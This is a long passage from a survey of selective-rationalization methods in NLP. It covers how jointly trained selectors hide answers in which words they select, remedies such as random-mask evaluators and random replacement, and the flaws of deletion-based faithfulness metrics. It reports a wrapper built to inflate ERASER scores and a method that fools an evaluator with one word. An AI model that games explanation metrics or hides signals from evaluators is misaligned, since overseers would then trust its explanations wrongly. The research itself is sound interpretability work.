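An information bottleneck limits what passes through the rationale, but a calculation from the loss that Paranjape and colleagues published suggests that it does not prevent encoding. (This is a derivation, not an experimental result.) In the earlier example of ten sentences with π = 0.1, a selector certain to keep one particular sentence incurs a penalty of ln 10 + 9 ln(10/9), or about 3.25 nats. The penalty is the same whichever sentence it keeps, so a selector that keeps the sentence about taste is penalized no more or less than one that keeps the first sentence of every good review and the last sentence of every bad one.

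The two totals then differ only in the prediction term, which can be lower for the code. Suppose the predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 from the sentence about taste and 0.99 from the code, because the selector used the whole review to choose the code. The prediction losses are −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01. With β = 1, the totals are 3.36 for the sentence and 3.26 for the code.

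Some codes incur an even smaller penalty. The penalty for keeping nothing is 10 ln(10/9), or about 1.05 nats, so a selector that keeps one sentence for good reviews and none for bad ones incurs about 2.15 nats on average if good and bad reviews are equally common. Always keeping the top tenth of the sentences at test time would break that code, but not the one that uses the first and last sentences.

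Computing the bottleneck exactly wouldn't rule out encoding. If two answers are equally common and the text settles which is right, a rationale that is a comma for one answer and a full stop for the other carries 1 bit about the text (ignoring the mark's position) and 1 bit about the answer, the maximum. A phrase of real evidence can't carry more about the answer, but it carries more about the text because phrases differ from review to review. The punctuation mark is therefore the better compression under the original objective, so the fact that a rationale is short and carries little information about the text is not evidence against encoding.

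### A definition of encoding

In these examples, the selection clearly carries the answer. For a general test, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, note that a rationale reveals both the values of the selected inputs and the fact that the selector chose them. Encoding occurs when the fact that those inputs were chosen adds information about the answer beyond what their values provide.

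Let v be a set of input positions, let a be the values found there, and let E_v equal 1 when the selector chooses exactly v. An explanation method encodes if, for some set of explanations that it produces with more than zero probability,

Y is not independent of E_v, given X_v = a

Puli and colleagues illustrate this with a method that explains diagnoses of pneumonia or a common cold. The method displays the patient's height when pneumonia is likely given all the data, and the patient's hair colour otherwise. A reader who knows this rule can tell that pneumonia is likely from the fact that height is displayed, even though the height itself, such as 170 cm, gives no information about pneumonia.

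They also prove an equivalent version with two conditions. First, the selected values must leave it uncertain whether the selector would have chosen those positions. Second, knowing that it chose them must change the probabilities of the answers. The troponin example meets both conditions because the scan doesn't show why the selector chose it, and the choice gives information about troponin that the scan may not show. Adding the troponin value to the rationale would remove the uncertainty and therefore the encoding.

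A method that doesn't encode therefore has what Puli and colleagues call a "what you see is what you get" property, meaning that any predictive power in the rationale comes from the values it shows. This rules out the first-and-last-word code, the punctuation code and the hidden use of "Iran", but not interlocking. A selector that always keeps the second sentence can't encode anything, because a constant choice carries no information.

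The definition is also strict. If a selector always keeps the strongest sentence of each review, and that sentence is mildly positive, the reader can infer that the review contained no strongly negative sentence, which is extra information about the rating. The selector therefore encodes a little, even though its rationale is real evidence. The amount of encoding matters as well as its presence, and Puli and colleagues also propose a way to measure the amount.

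The definition can apply to the correct answer Y or to a model's output, depending on whether the rationale is meant to explain the data or the model. Either way, it does not describe how the predictor uses the values it receives.

### Adding an adversary

Several groups have tried to discourage codes through adversarial training. Yu and colleagues add a second predictor that sees only the text the selector left out, and train the selector to make this predictor fail. The first-and-last-word code leaves nearly all the evidence outside the rationale, so the second predictor succeeds and the selector's loss rises. They prove that a rationale minimises the new loss if it meets all their conditions, one of which is that the leftover text is much less informative than the rationale.

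Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) found in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that the selector can include all the evidence along with its original cue, while the predictor still uses only the cue. The rationale then looks far more reasonable but is no more faithful.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses an opponent to attack the code between selector and predictor. Suppose that pictures of boats and pictures of islands both contain sea and sky. A selector called Merlin sends the predictor, Arthur, a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. A rival selector, Morgana, tries to mislead Arthur by sending sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur doesn't know which of them sent a patch and may answer "Don't know!". If he follows the code, he mistakes Morgana's boat for an island, so Merlin does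 better by sending patches that occur in only one class.

In this version, Arthur fails on an input if he misses the right class given Merlin's patch or gives the wrong class given Morgana's. If the best Arthur fails on a share ε of the inputs, even against the best Morgana, then Merlin's features are guaranteed to determine the class completely on some subset containing at least 1 − ε of the data.

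The restriction to a subset matters, as one constructed dataset shows. Its first class has six pictures of a single fish and one picture of six fruits, and its second class has six pictures of a single fruit and one picture of six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second wherever possible, and Arthur fails on only 2 of the 14 pictures. But each individual fish and fruit appears once in each class, so no single feature indicates the class across the whole dataset. A bound for all the data needs a correction for this kind of imbalance, and that correction is difficult to calculate for complex data.

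The proofs assume two classes, and Wäldchen and colleagues tested the method on two small datasets. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on the same framework. An earlier adversarial scheme by Chang and colleagues also has a proof, but it assumes that words occur independently within each class, which isn't true of real text. All of these results concern how informative the selected features are, not how the selector chose them.

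### The unexplained selector

Zheng and colleagues make that last point their main objection. They build a model in three steps. An ordinary classifier reads the whole text and decides whether it is positive. A selector then keeps the first word if the decision was positive and the first two words if it was negative. A second classifier learns to recover the decision from this rationale. To disguise this encoding, the selector can instead keep the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on the decision. A neural network can learn to imitate the first classifier and the selector together, so that the result looks like any other select-then-predict model. Its rationales seem sensible, but the decision comes from a classifier that nobody can interpret. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting a rationale without understanding how it was selected is no different from accepting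 a prediction at face value.

They also tested whether people can understand a selector from its behaviour. They trained two models on short film-review excerpts, one following Lei and colleagues and one following Bastings and colleagues, and replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "piece" with "slice". Human raters judged that 91 of 100 replacements preserved the sentiment, and that in those 91 the same rationale would still support the prediction. When the prediction stayed the same, the rationale still changed in 22.6% of cases for the first model and 33.5% for the second. In the second model, over 70% of the rationale changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away.

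Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge then studied ten real selections and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing.

The test shows that these selectors were unstable and hard to predict, but it doesn't establish the argument's broader conclusion that they hid decisions. If several fragments of a sentence support the same prediction, a selector may switch between them for no important reason. Both models were also weak, with accuracies of 43.3% and 47.3% on a five-way task.

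A restricted predictor still supports some of the uses that Jacovi and Goldberg say a rationale should serve. Someone disputing a decision can object that the model left out an important passage, or that the selected text doesn't justify the outcome. A developer can separate errors where the model selected the wrong text from those where it misjudged the right text. Because the predictor can't read the excluded words, a developer can also hold the mask fixed, edit the kept words and see exactly how the output changes. This experiment can reveal whether the selector is encoding the answer in the positions of the kept words, because a predictor that relies on position will give the same output when the words change.

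The defence is weaker for claims that something played no part in a prediction. Jain and colleagues argue for faithful explanations partly because people need to know whether a model exploits sensitive features such as gender. If a rationale contains no gendered words, the predictor didn't receive any, but the selector may still have used them to choose the rationale, as it used "Iran".

### Predicting first and selecting afterwards

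Jacovi and Goldberg's alternative, predict-select-verify, makes the early decision official:

1. The predictor reads the full text and gives its answer.
2. The selector picks a passage that supports this answer.
3. The predictor reads the passage alone, and the passage counts as a rationale only if the answer stays the same.

The model decides from the full text before the selector runs, so the selector can't influence the decision and the model loses no accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that Trojan explanations and dominant selectors become impossible.

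They also suggest asking why the model preferred one answer to another. In one example, a model classified a news story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology when the correct label was business. When the headline was removed, the model answered business. Adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to switch the answer, so a developer can see which words changed it.

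The check can't rule out that the predictor's original answer depended on text outside the passage, because the predictor read the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the passage contains all the evidence. The check establishes that the passage is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Zheng and colleagues object that even the evidence of sufficiency may be weak, because a model trained on complete sentences can respond arbitrarily when most of the words are masked. Jacovi and Goldberg partly anticipate this by including randomly masked texts in the predictor's training. They also concede that a passage can pass the check and still be trivial. In their example of a long, mixed review of a book holder, the single word "nice" would support a positive verdict without revealing how the model weighed the complaints.

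## Experiments that look for answers hidden in the selection

Jethani and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces the codes their lemmas describe, using data where they knew the true evidence or could easily see it.

### Ten digits from one pixel

One of their datasets was MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels (28 × 28). They trained L2X, an existing select-then-predict method that keeps a fixed number of features, to pass only one pixel per image to its predictor. The predictor classified 96.0% of the images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network given the whole image.

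The brightness of one pixel can't identify a digit that reliably, so the selector's choice of pixel must carry the information. Choosing one of 784 pixels can convey log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A selector that first classifies the image can therefore signal the digit by the pixel's position alone.

Such a code should be useless to a model that never learned it. Jethani and colleagues built an independent evaluator model, EVAL-X, and gave it the pixels that L2X had chosen. EVAL-X classified 11.4% of the digits correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

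### How random masks remove the code

EVAL-X is a predictor that learns from random selections. For each training example, a coin flip decides whether each feature stays, and the network learns to predict the answer from the features that remain. It maximises

E[log q(y | m(x, r))], where each entry of r is 1 with probability 0.5

and m(x, r) is the input with the dropped features blanked out. The coin flips ignore the input, so the pattern of the mask carries no information about the answer. Take the code that keeps the first sentence of every good review and the last sentence of every bad one. Under random masks, the first sentence is no more likely to survive in a good review than in a bad one. The network gains nothing by learning its position and has to use its words. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best possible EVAL-X gives the true probability of each answer given the values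 it sees.

They rejected two simpler evaluators. A model trained only on complete inputs may respond unpredictably when most of an input is missing. A new model trained on the selector's output can learn the selector's code, just as the original predictor did.

REAL-X, the paper's proposed replacement for L2X, applies the same idea during training by training its predictor only on random masks. The selector then learns to choose as few features as possible while that predictor still gives the right answer. The predictor never adjusts to the selector's choices, so the two can't jointly learn a code. On the digits, REAL-X scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X, and the pixels it selected lay along the strokes of the digit. The paper doesn't explain the seven-point gap. The selector may have learned to exploit quirks of its own predictor that a separately trained evaluator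 doesn't share.

EVAL-X has difficulty with very short selections. A random mask keeps about 392 of the 784 pixels, so the network will almost never have seen a single pixel alone in training, and this may explain some of the fall to 11.4%. The conclusion about L2X holds regardless, because one pixel couldn't support 96% accuracy. The result is less clear for INVASE, another existing method, which can keep a different number of features for each input. Its accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%, but Jethani and colleagues saw that it chose much the same pixels for every digit, and a selection that doesn't vary can't encode the answer.

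EVAL-X was also checked on a smaller problem with 11 features, where a separate network could be trained for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. On a measure of prediction quality that runs from 0 to 1, EVAL-X scored the selections at most 0.027 lower than the separate networks did. This is reassuring for 11 features, but it doesn't show that EVAL-X is as accurate with 784. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) also describes explanations that encode predictions in ways EVAL-X doesn't detect.

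### A planted branch and an enlarged heart

Each example in the 11-feature data consisted of 11 independent random numbers, and the sign of the eleventh determined which of two formulas set the probability of the answer. The formulas used different features, so the eleventh number had the same role as troponin in the hospital example.

Across three versions of the data, REAL-X selected the branching feature in 100% of examples. L2X selected it in 24%, 31% and 62%, INVASE in 38% to 47%, and BASE-X in 25% to 35%. The BASE-X result is the most informative because BASE-X uses the same optimisation procedure as REAL-X but trains its two parts together. The lemma predicts 0% for an optimal joint model. Jethani and colleagues attribute the higher figures to incomplete training in INVASE and, in L2X, to a fixed number of selections that sometimes left room for the extra feature. But REAL-X had more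 false alarms than INVASE or BASE-X. In the first version, 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for each of the other two.

In the first version, L2X left out the branching feature three times in four, yet EVAL-X was almost as accurate with L2X's selections (68.4%) as with REAL-X's (68.6%). Someone who had only these scores and didn't know about the planted feature would have had little reason to prefer REAL-X.

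Jethani and colleagues also used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Doctors diagnose this condition by comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest, so a good selection should include the edges of both. The methods selected small patches of each image. The table compares their accuracy (%) on digits and X-rays.

| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
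|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 70.3 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 74.3 | 52.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 74.3 | 51.7 |

A network that saw the full X-ray scored 78.0%. All four methods scored within four points of that with their own predictors. But when EVAL-X was given the selections of the three jointly trained methods, it did little better than guessing. With 300 test images, guessing could produce a score of 54% by luck.

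Two radiologists then ranked the four selections for each of 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. These rankings measure plausibility, but here they agree with the evaluator.

### Hiding a feature behind a blank

A selector can hide a feature even when the two branches use overlapping evidence. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on days below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days, so the temperature matters every day. Most methods replace an unselected feature with a fixed value such as zero, and that value can come to carry information.

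Their proof starts with a selector that always passes on the temperature. It then changes the selector to drop the temperature on warm days, and the predictor to treat a missing temperature as "warm". The predictions are exactly as good as before, because they depend only on which side of 20°C the temperature is. The penalty is lower, because the selector keeps one feature fewer on warm days, so training favours the pair that hides the temperature. The selector can hide it in whichever range is more common, and so at least as often as that range occurs, which is 50% of the time when the two are equally likely. This is an existence proof, and Ellinson and colleagues point out that training may not find this solution or may find a worse one.

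They tested it on the same kind of planted data. In 20 runs per version, INVASE correctly marked the branching feature as important about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%, while the median for REAL-X was 100%. The branching feature accounted for nearly all of the relevant features INVASE missed. If INVASE had always marked it, the share of relevant features it found would have risen from between 83% and 90% to at least 99.8%. In a further run with slightly correlated features, INVASE marked the branching feature only 5.9% of the time.

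Hide&Seek, their own method, trains its selector and predictor together but replaces the blank with a random value of the same feature. A dropped temperature becomes the temperature of some other day, so the predictor can't easily tell that anything is missing. The mask mⱼ can take any value from 0 to 1, and the predictor receives

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

where x̂ⱼ is the random replacement. The median rate at which Hide&Seek found the branching feature was 100%, and its average stayed above 99% even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9.

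Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible with all-or-nothing masks and replacements drawn to fit the features that remain. Their argument requires altered inputs to look exactly like real ones, which can fail if the choice to replace a value depends on the value itself. Suppose warm and cold days are equally common, temperature is unrelated to the other features, and the selector keeps the temperature only on cold days. On warm days the predictor gets a random temperature, which is cold half the time. A quarter of all days then look warm, and all of these are warm. The rest look cold, but only two thirds of them are. By this calculation, the predictor receives about 0.31 bits about whether the day is warm. Replacing the temperature on a random half of all days would give it 0.19 bits, so the selector's choice still conveys some information. Leaving the temperature blank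 on warm days would convey the full 1 bit. With random replacement, hiding a feature therefore lowers accuracy, which fits the experimental results, but some information can still leak.

These experiments used images and tables of numbers. The fix may be harder to apply to text, because a random word in the middle of a sentence usually stands out. Ellinson and colleagues note that a predictor could exploit their replacements if it had learned the joint distribution of the features well enough to detect the odd ones. A pretrained language model has learned something very like this distribution for words.

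### Predicting decisions from the mask alone

The experiments on text have no planted signal. Jacovi and Goldberg instead tested how well a second network could predict a model's decision from the mask alone. The table gives the second network's accuracy (%) on three of their six datasets. A dash means they couldn't get a model to train.

| Model | Film reviews (IMDB) | Product reviews (Elec) | News topics (AG News) |
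|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Lei and colleagues | 69.1 | 60.8 | 41.4 |
| Bastings and colleagues | – | – | 42.4 |
| FRESH | 54.2 | 58.4 | 35.4 |

On a task about medical trials with three possible answers, masks from the model by Lei and colleagues gave 33.5% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, and masks from FRESH gave 38.9%.

In a second test, the network saw only the rationale's length and its number of punctuation marks and capital letters. For the model of Lei and colleagues, the network predicted 57.8% of decisions on film reviews from these measures, compared with 51.2% from the same measures of the full text. On news topics the figures were 46.8% and 41.4%. The selection had therefore strengthened a signal that was weak or absent in the original text.

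Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that nothing guarantees the predictor ignores such signals. A mask can predict a decision even if the selector isn't hiding the answer in it. If positive film reviews tend to give their verdict in the last sentence and negative ones in the first, a selector that always finds the verdict will produce different masks for the two groups. The selected words already reveal the verdict, so their positions add no information about it, and by the definition of Puli and colleagues this needn't be encoding. The results for FRESH also suggest that masks can predict decisions without a hidden code. Its masks do so on most of the datasets, although its extractor never trains with the final classifier and so can't develop a code with it.

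*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) uses this kind of test to screen models. Its rationale network degenerated in most cases, usually by using the position of the selected text, and often with the first sentence. The researchers rejected any version of the model whose selections for the two classes differed by more than 20% in any tenth of the document, or in the first or second sentence. This rule should catch the first-and-last-sentence code, but it would miss a code that selects a comma for one class and a full stop for the other if both came from the same part of the text. It could also reject the honest selector of film verdicts.

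### Codes that grow in clean text

The full-stop code that Liu and colleagues described can start by accident and then strengthen itself. Suppose that early in training the selector happens to pass on a full stop from 60 of 100 good reviews and 20 of 100 bad ones. Of the full stops that reach the predictor, 75% come from good reviews. Once the predictor starts to treat them as a sign of a good review, training rewards the selector for widening the difference.

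They tested whether a predictor would learn from such material by training a selector to keep about 10% of the text of beer reviews, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these arbitrary fragments learned to classify the aroma rating as good or bad with about 95% accuracy, nearly as well as one trained on full reviews. The full-review predictor scored about 58% on the same fragments, so they seemed to contain little real evidence.

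However, the 95% is accuracy on the training reviews, and the predictor did much worse on new ones, so it had probably memorised many of the fragments. The 58% may also underestimate the fragments' content, because that predictor had never trained on fragments. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of a systematic code, but it shows how a predictor can reward a selector for passing on almost anything, which is enough to start the process.

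Their remedy adds an attacker, a second selector trained to find fragments that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned to treat full stops as a sign of praise, the attacker can select a full stop from a bad review. Training then pushes the predictor towards a probability of 0.5 for whatever the attacker selects. The attacker may sometimes select real praise from a bad review, which would make the predictor less confident in good evidence. Liu and colleagues show that this damage is limited as long as praise is at least as common in good reviews as in bad ones. In the worst case, half the examples push the predictor's probability for "good" towards 1 and half push it towards 0.5, so the predictor still gives "good" a probability of 0.75.

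The attacker succeeded at a very high rate against a standard model on the beer reviews. After training with the remedy, it succeeded about half the time, as it would against a predictor that answered at random on its fragments. This mainly confirms that the training achieved its aim. Agreement with human-marked rationales, scored from 0 to 100 by combining precision and coverage, rose by between 0.9 and 9.0 points in nine comparisons. On hotel reviews about service, it rose from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. Without the remedy, the model was right almost every time even though the text it chose mostly disagreed with what people marked.

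An earlier proposal changed the training goal itself. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, judged a rationale by the text left after removing it. Their criterion, MRD (for "maximizing the remaining discrepancy"), looks for the Z that maximises

D(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|X₋Z))

where X₋Z is the text without the rationale. They designed it for misleading patterns in the data, such as praise for a beer's taste, which tends to accompany a good score for appearance. Taking out the remarks on taste leaves the remarks on appearance, so the prediction shouldn't change and the selector earns nothing. A full stop should earn nothing for the same reason. MRD improved agreement with human rationales by up to 10.4% over several recent methods. Its weak point is repetition. If a review states its verdict twice, removing either statement changes little, and the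 criterion gives little credit for real evidence.

### Pretrained and large language models

Most of the early text experiments used small networks. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that larger pretrained models chose worse rationales. They rebuilt the design of Lei and colleagues with BERT, a pretrained transformer with 110 million parameters. Agreement with human rationales for beer aroma was 32.0, compared with 41.8 for a one-layer recurrent network. They attribute this to BERT's layers, each of which mixes information between words, until the words' internal representations are so alike that the selector cannot easily separate evidence from filler.

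They also counted the test reviews where the model was right but the rationale showed no clear reason why. A review qualified if the prediction was correct, the rationale contained at most 20% of the words people had marked, and at least a set share of the rationale was punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions. The proportion of reviews that qualified was 47.7% when that share was set at 30%, and 12.4% when it was set at 50%. The 30% threshold is lenient, since such words make up a large part of ordinary English. The count also can't distinguish encoding from a poor choice of evidence that happened to be enough for a correct prediction.

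Researchers still build select-then-predict models, though mostly small ones. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) trains a small BERT model to imitate the rationales and predictions of a larger one. This helps with the "chicken and egg" dilemma of joint training, where the selector and predictor each depend on the other to learn. A small model that copies the larger one's selections could presumably also copy any answers encoded in them.

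Researchers usually ask large language models for a rationale directly. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), two such models read 250 clinical-trial protocols, predicted whether each trial would be completed and quoted up to five pieces of evidence. *SAE-Audit* compared the effect of deleting the quoted passages with that of deleting random ones. By this test, the quotations were less faithful than the explanations from a simpler predictor built on concepts extracted from a network's activations. Encoding is less of a concern here because the model predicts from the whole protocol, so its quotations don't need to carry the answer. But this also removes the only guarantee that select-then-predict rationales provide, which is that the predictor had no other input.

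### When nobody knows the true evidence

The one-pixel result is persuasive because a single pixel can't identify a digit, and the branching experiments work because the researchers wrote the formulas. Together they show that joint training does produce codes and that random masks or random replacements can greatly reduce them. They don't show how often this happens with real reviews or medical records. The figure of 24% to 62% for L2X comes from data designed to contain a feature worth hiding, and it may be higher or lower on other data.

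Ellinson and colleagues took real records of credit-card customers but generated the answers from formulas, with age as the branching feature. Many of the other features, such as bills from successive months, were strongly correlated. In the three branching versions, 28% to 39% of the features that Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant, compared with 3% or 4% on the artificial data. REAL-X did about as badly, at 35% to 41%. Removing the code didn't make the selections accurate once the inputs resembled real ones. The researchers could measure these errors only because they had generated the answers themselves. When they used the customers' actual defaults as the answers, they could report how well each method predicted but not whether it had picked the right features.

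## Scoring rationales by deleting text and by asking people

With real reviews and medical records, nobody has planted the evidence. Researchers therefore usually test a rationale by deleting words and watching what happens to the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues included two scores of this kind in their ERASER benchmark. Both start from p, the probability that the model gives to its own predicted answer:

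comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, by Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, uses the example review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7. Removing the rationale's words lowers the probability to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the rationale alone gives 0.65, sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction weakens without those words. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, which means the rationale alone nearly reproduces the prediction.

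Many explanation methods give every word an importance score instead of picking a rationale. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete (or keep) the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results. One such method, LIME, fits a simple model to the predictions on many altered copies of a text. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random importance scores. DeYoung and colleagues did not compute comprehensiveness or sufficiency for select-then-predict models, which they regarded as "inherently faithful", so the two measures mostly test explanations of models that read the whole text.

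Even a perfect explanation may not score well. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two models that add up four features to reach an output of 1. In one model the features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Deleting them in that order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and the score is the average of these drops, 0.75. In the other model the features contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the score is 0.90. Both explanations are correct, but the explanation of the model that relies on fewer features scores higher.

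The best attainable comprehensiveness also varies between neural networks. Edin and colleagues tried every order of deletion on short Yelp reviews and found that it was around 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the first network but poor for the second. When they rescaled the scores to each network's range, the ranking of networks changed, but the ranking of explanation methods within a network hardly changed.

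### Text with holes

A text with half its words missing is unlike anything the model was trained on, so when the probability falls, the cause may be either the lost evidence or the unfamiliar input. This is called the out-of-distribution objection. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a stronger version in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, using the example of a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. The test deletes a word by replacing it with a blank marker, so every deletion produces the same input, a single blank. The training data contained no blanks, so the model's response to one depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights.

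Suppose two copies of this model, trained from different starting weights, both give "delightful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one copy gives a blank input 0.90 and the other gives it 0.20, the comprehensiveness scores are 0.05 and 0.75, even though both copies learned the same thing about the word.

Hase and colleagues propose adding a second copy of every training text with most of its words removed at random. Over six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the models' predictions much more stable on incomplete text. It also lowered the scores of many explanations. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of selections found by random search fell from 56 points to 32 (out of 100). Some of the original score apparently came from unfamiliar gaps easily pushing the model's confidence towards 0 or 1.

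Random search, which tries many arbitrary selections of text on the model and keeps the one with the best score, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. With a more careful search on medical-trial reports, Hase and colleagues found selections that made the model 21 points more confident than the full input did. Such selections get a better sufficiency score than ones that exactly match the model's confidence on the full input. But they may leave out evidence against the answer, or exploit a quirk in how the model handles gaps in the text.

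### Retraining on the altered text

Another response is to train a new model on the altered inputs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this method for images and called it ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important from every training and test image, then trains a new network on what is left. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the explanation gets a good score.

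The new network can also learn from the shape of the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the network must determine whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so the hole appears on the object's side and reveals the answer. Accuracy stays high, and the good explanation gets a bad score. If the test instead keeps the marked pixels and deletes the rest, the leak raises the score of a selector that encodes the answer in its mask.

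Rong and colleagues measured the leak on a standard set of small photographs with ten classes. A network that saw only the masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. They reduced the leak by filling each hole with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels. This works because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, which isn't true of neighbouring words.

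The shape of the deleted region also affects the score. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half of each bird photograph without using a model to choose the pixels. Retrained accuracy was 71% when they deleted scattered pixels and 28% when they deleted a single rectangle. Lower accuracy counts as a better explanation, so the random rectangle scores far better than the random scatter. They also found that blurring the importance maps from real methods improved the scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the model.

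### Better scores for the same explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed how far someone can raise the ERASER scores on purpose. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input is an ordinary text, a rationale on its own, or a text with its rationale removed, and wrapped the detector around an existing model. Ordinary texts go to the original model, so its answers to them don't change. The wrapper sets the probability of the predicted answer to 1 for a lone rationale and to 0 for a text without its rationale. In the two-sentence review example, comprehensiveness rises from 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 to 0.7 − 0 = 0.7.

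The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews, where each rationale was the top 10% of the words. The model's task score was 92.4 in every case.

| Source of the rationale | Original model | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Randomly chosen words scored better with the wrapper than any real method did without it. Sufficiency improved much less, by 0.05 on average, because the model was already about 86% confident when given only the rationales. The detector sometimes mistakes an ordinary text for an altered one, which lowered the task score by up to 1.5 points on two other datasets. But for nearly all ordinary inputs, the predictions and rationales did not change.

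The experiment matters because the two scores depend on how a model treats inputs that no user will submit, and that treatment can change without any change in how the model handles real inputs. An honest developer wouldn't build this wrapper, but training a model to do well on the scores could unintentionally produce a milder version of the same effect.

Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, the evaluator that learns from random masks. They took a model's predicted label for a film review and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. The highlights depended on the model only through its prediction, so they contained no information about how the model had reached that prediction. Hsia and colleagues counted an encoding as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy fell more than 10% below the model's 92.5%.

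| Words highlighted | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X accuracy (%) | 61.5 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 92.4 |

EVAL-X therefore caught the encoding at one and five words but missed it at ten or more. Someone with access to the evaluator can fool it with only one word, by choosing a word that the evaluator associates with the desired label. The one-pixel result on handwritten digits still stands, because the evaluator could not predict the digit from those pixels. A selector is much harder to catch when it signals its answer with words that are associated with that answer.

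### Label leakage

Ordinary explanation methods can have a similar fault without anyone trying to cheat. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) studies methods that explain one particular answer, as LIME and most other popular methods do. These methods can give low importance to whatever counts against that answer. In the paper's example, a patient's chance of readmission is 55% given the hospital's notes, which say that the patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation drops "denies", the chance appears to be 80%.

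They proved three results about this leakage:

- A method that knows the true label can pick features that predict the label better than the full input does.
- A method that sees only the input cannot do this on average.
- A method that explains the model's predicted label belongs to the second group, but it can still make that label look too likely for particular inputs.

The proposed evaluation trains one evaluator on random masks, as EVAL-X does. It keeps the top n% of features for every n from 0 to 100 and plots the log probability the evaluator gives the true labels. A larger area under the curve is better, but a curve that rises above the full-input level suggests leakage. On heart traces, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes, the curves for many common methods rose above that level when the methods were given the true label. The curves for two alternatives designed to preserve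 the whole spread of probabilities mostly stayed below it.

In practice a user has only the predicted label, and the advantage was less clear in that setting. Methods that preserve the spread of probabilities did better on average for heart traces and retinal photographs. On the discharge notes, the only text in the study, LIME scored −0.614 and the best alternative scored −0.618, with overlapping margins of error. The test would probably also fail to detect the highlights that Hsia and colleagues built from predicted labels. Those highlights depend only on the input, so by the second result they can't score above the full-input level on average.

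### Large language models

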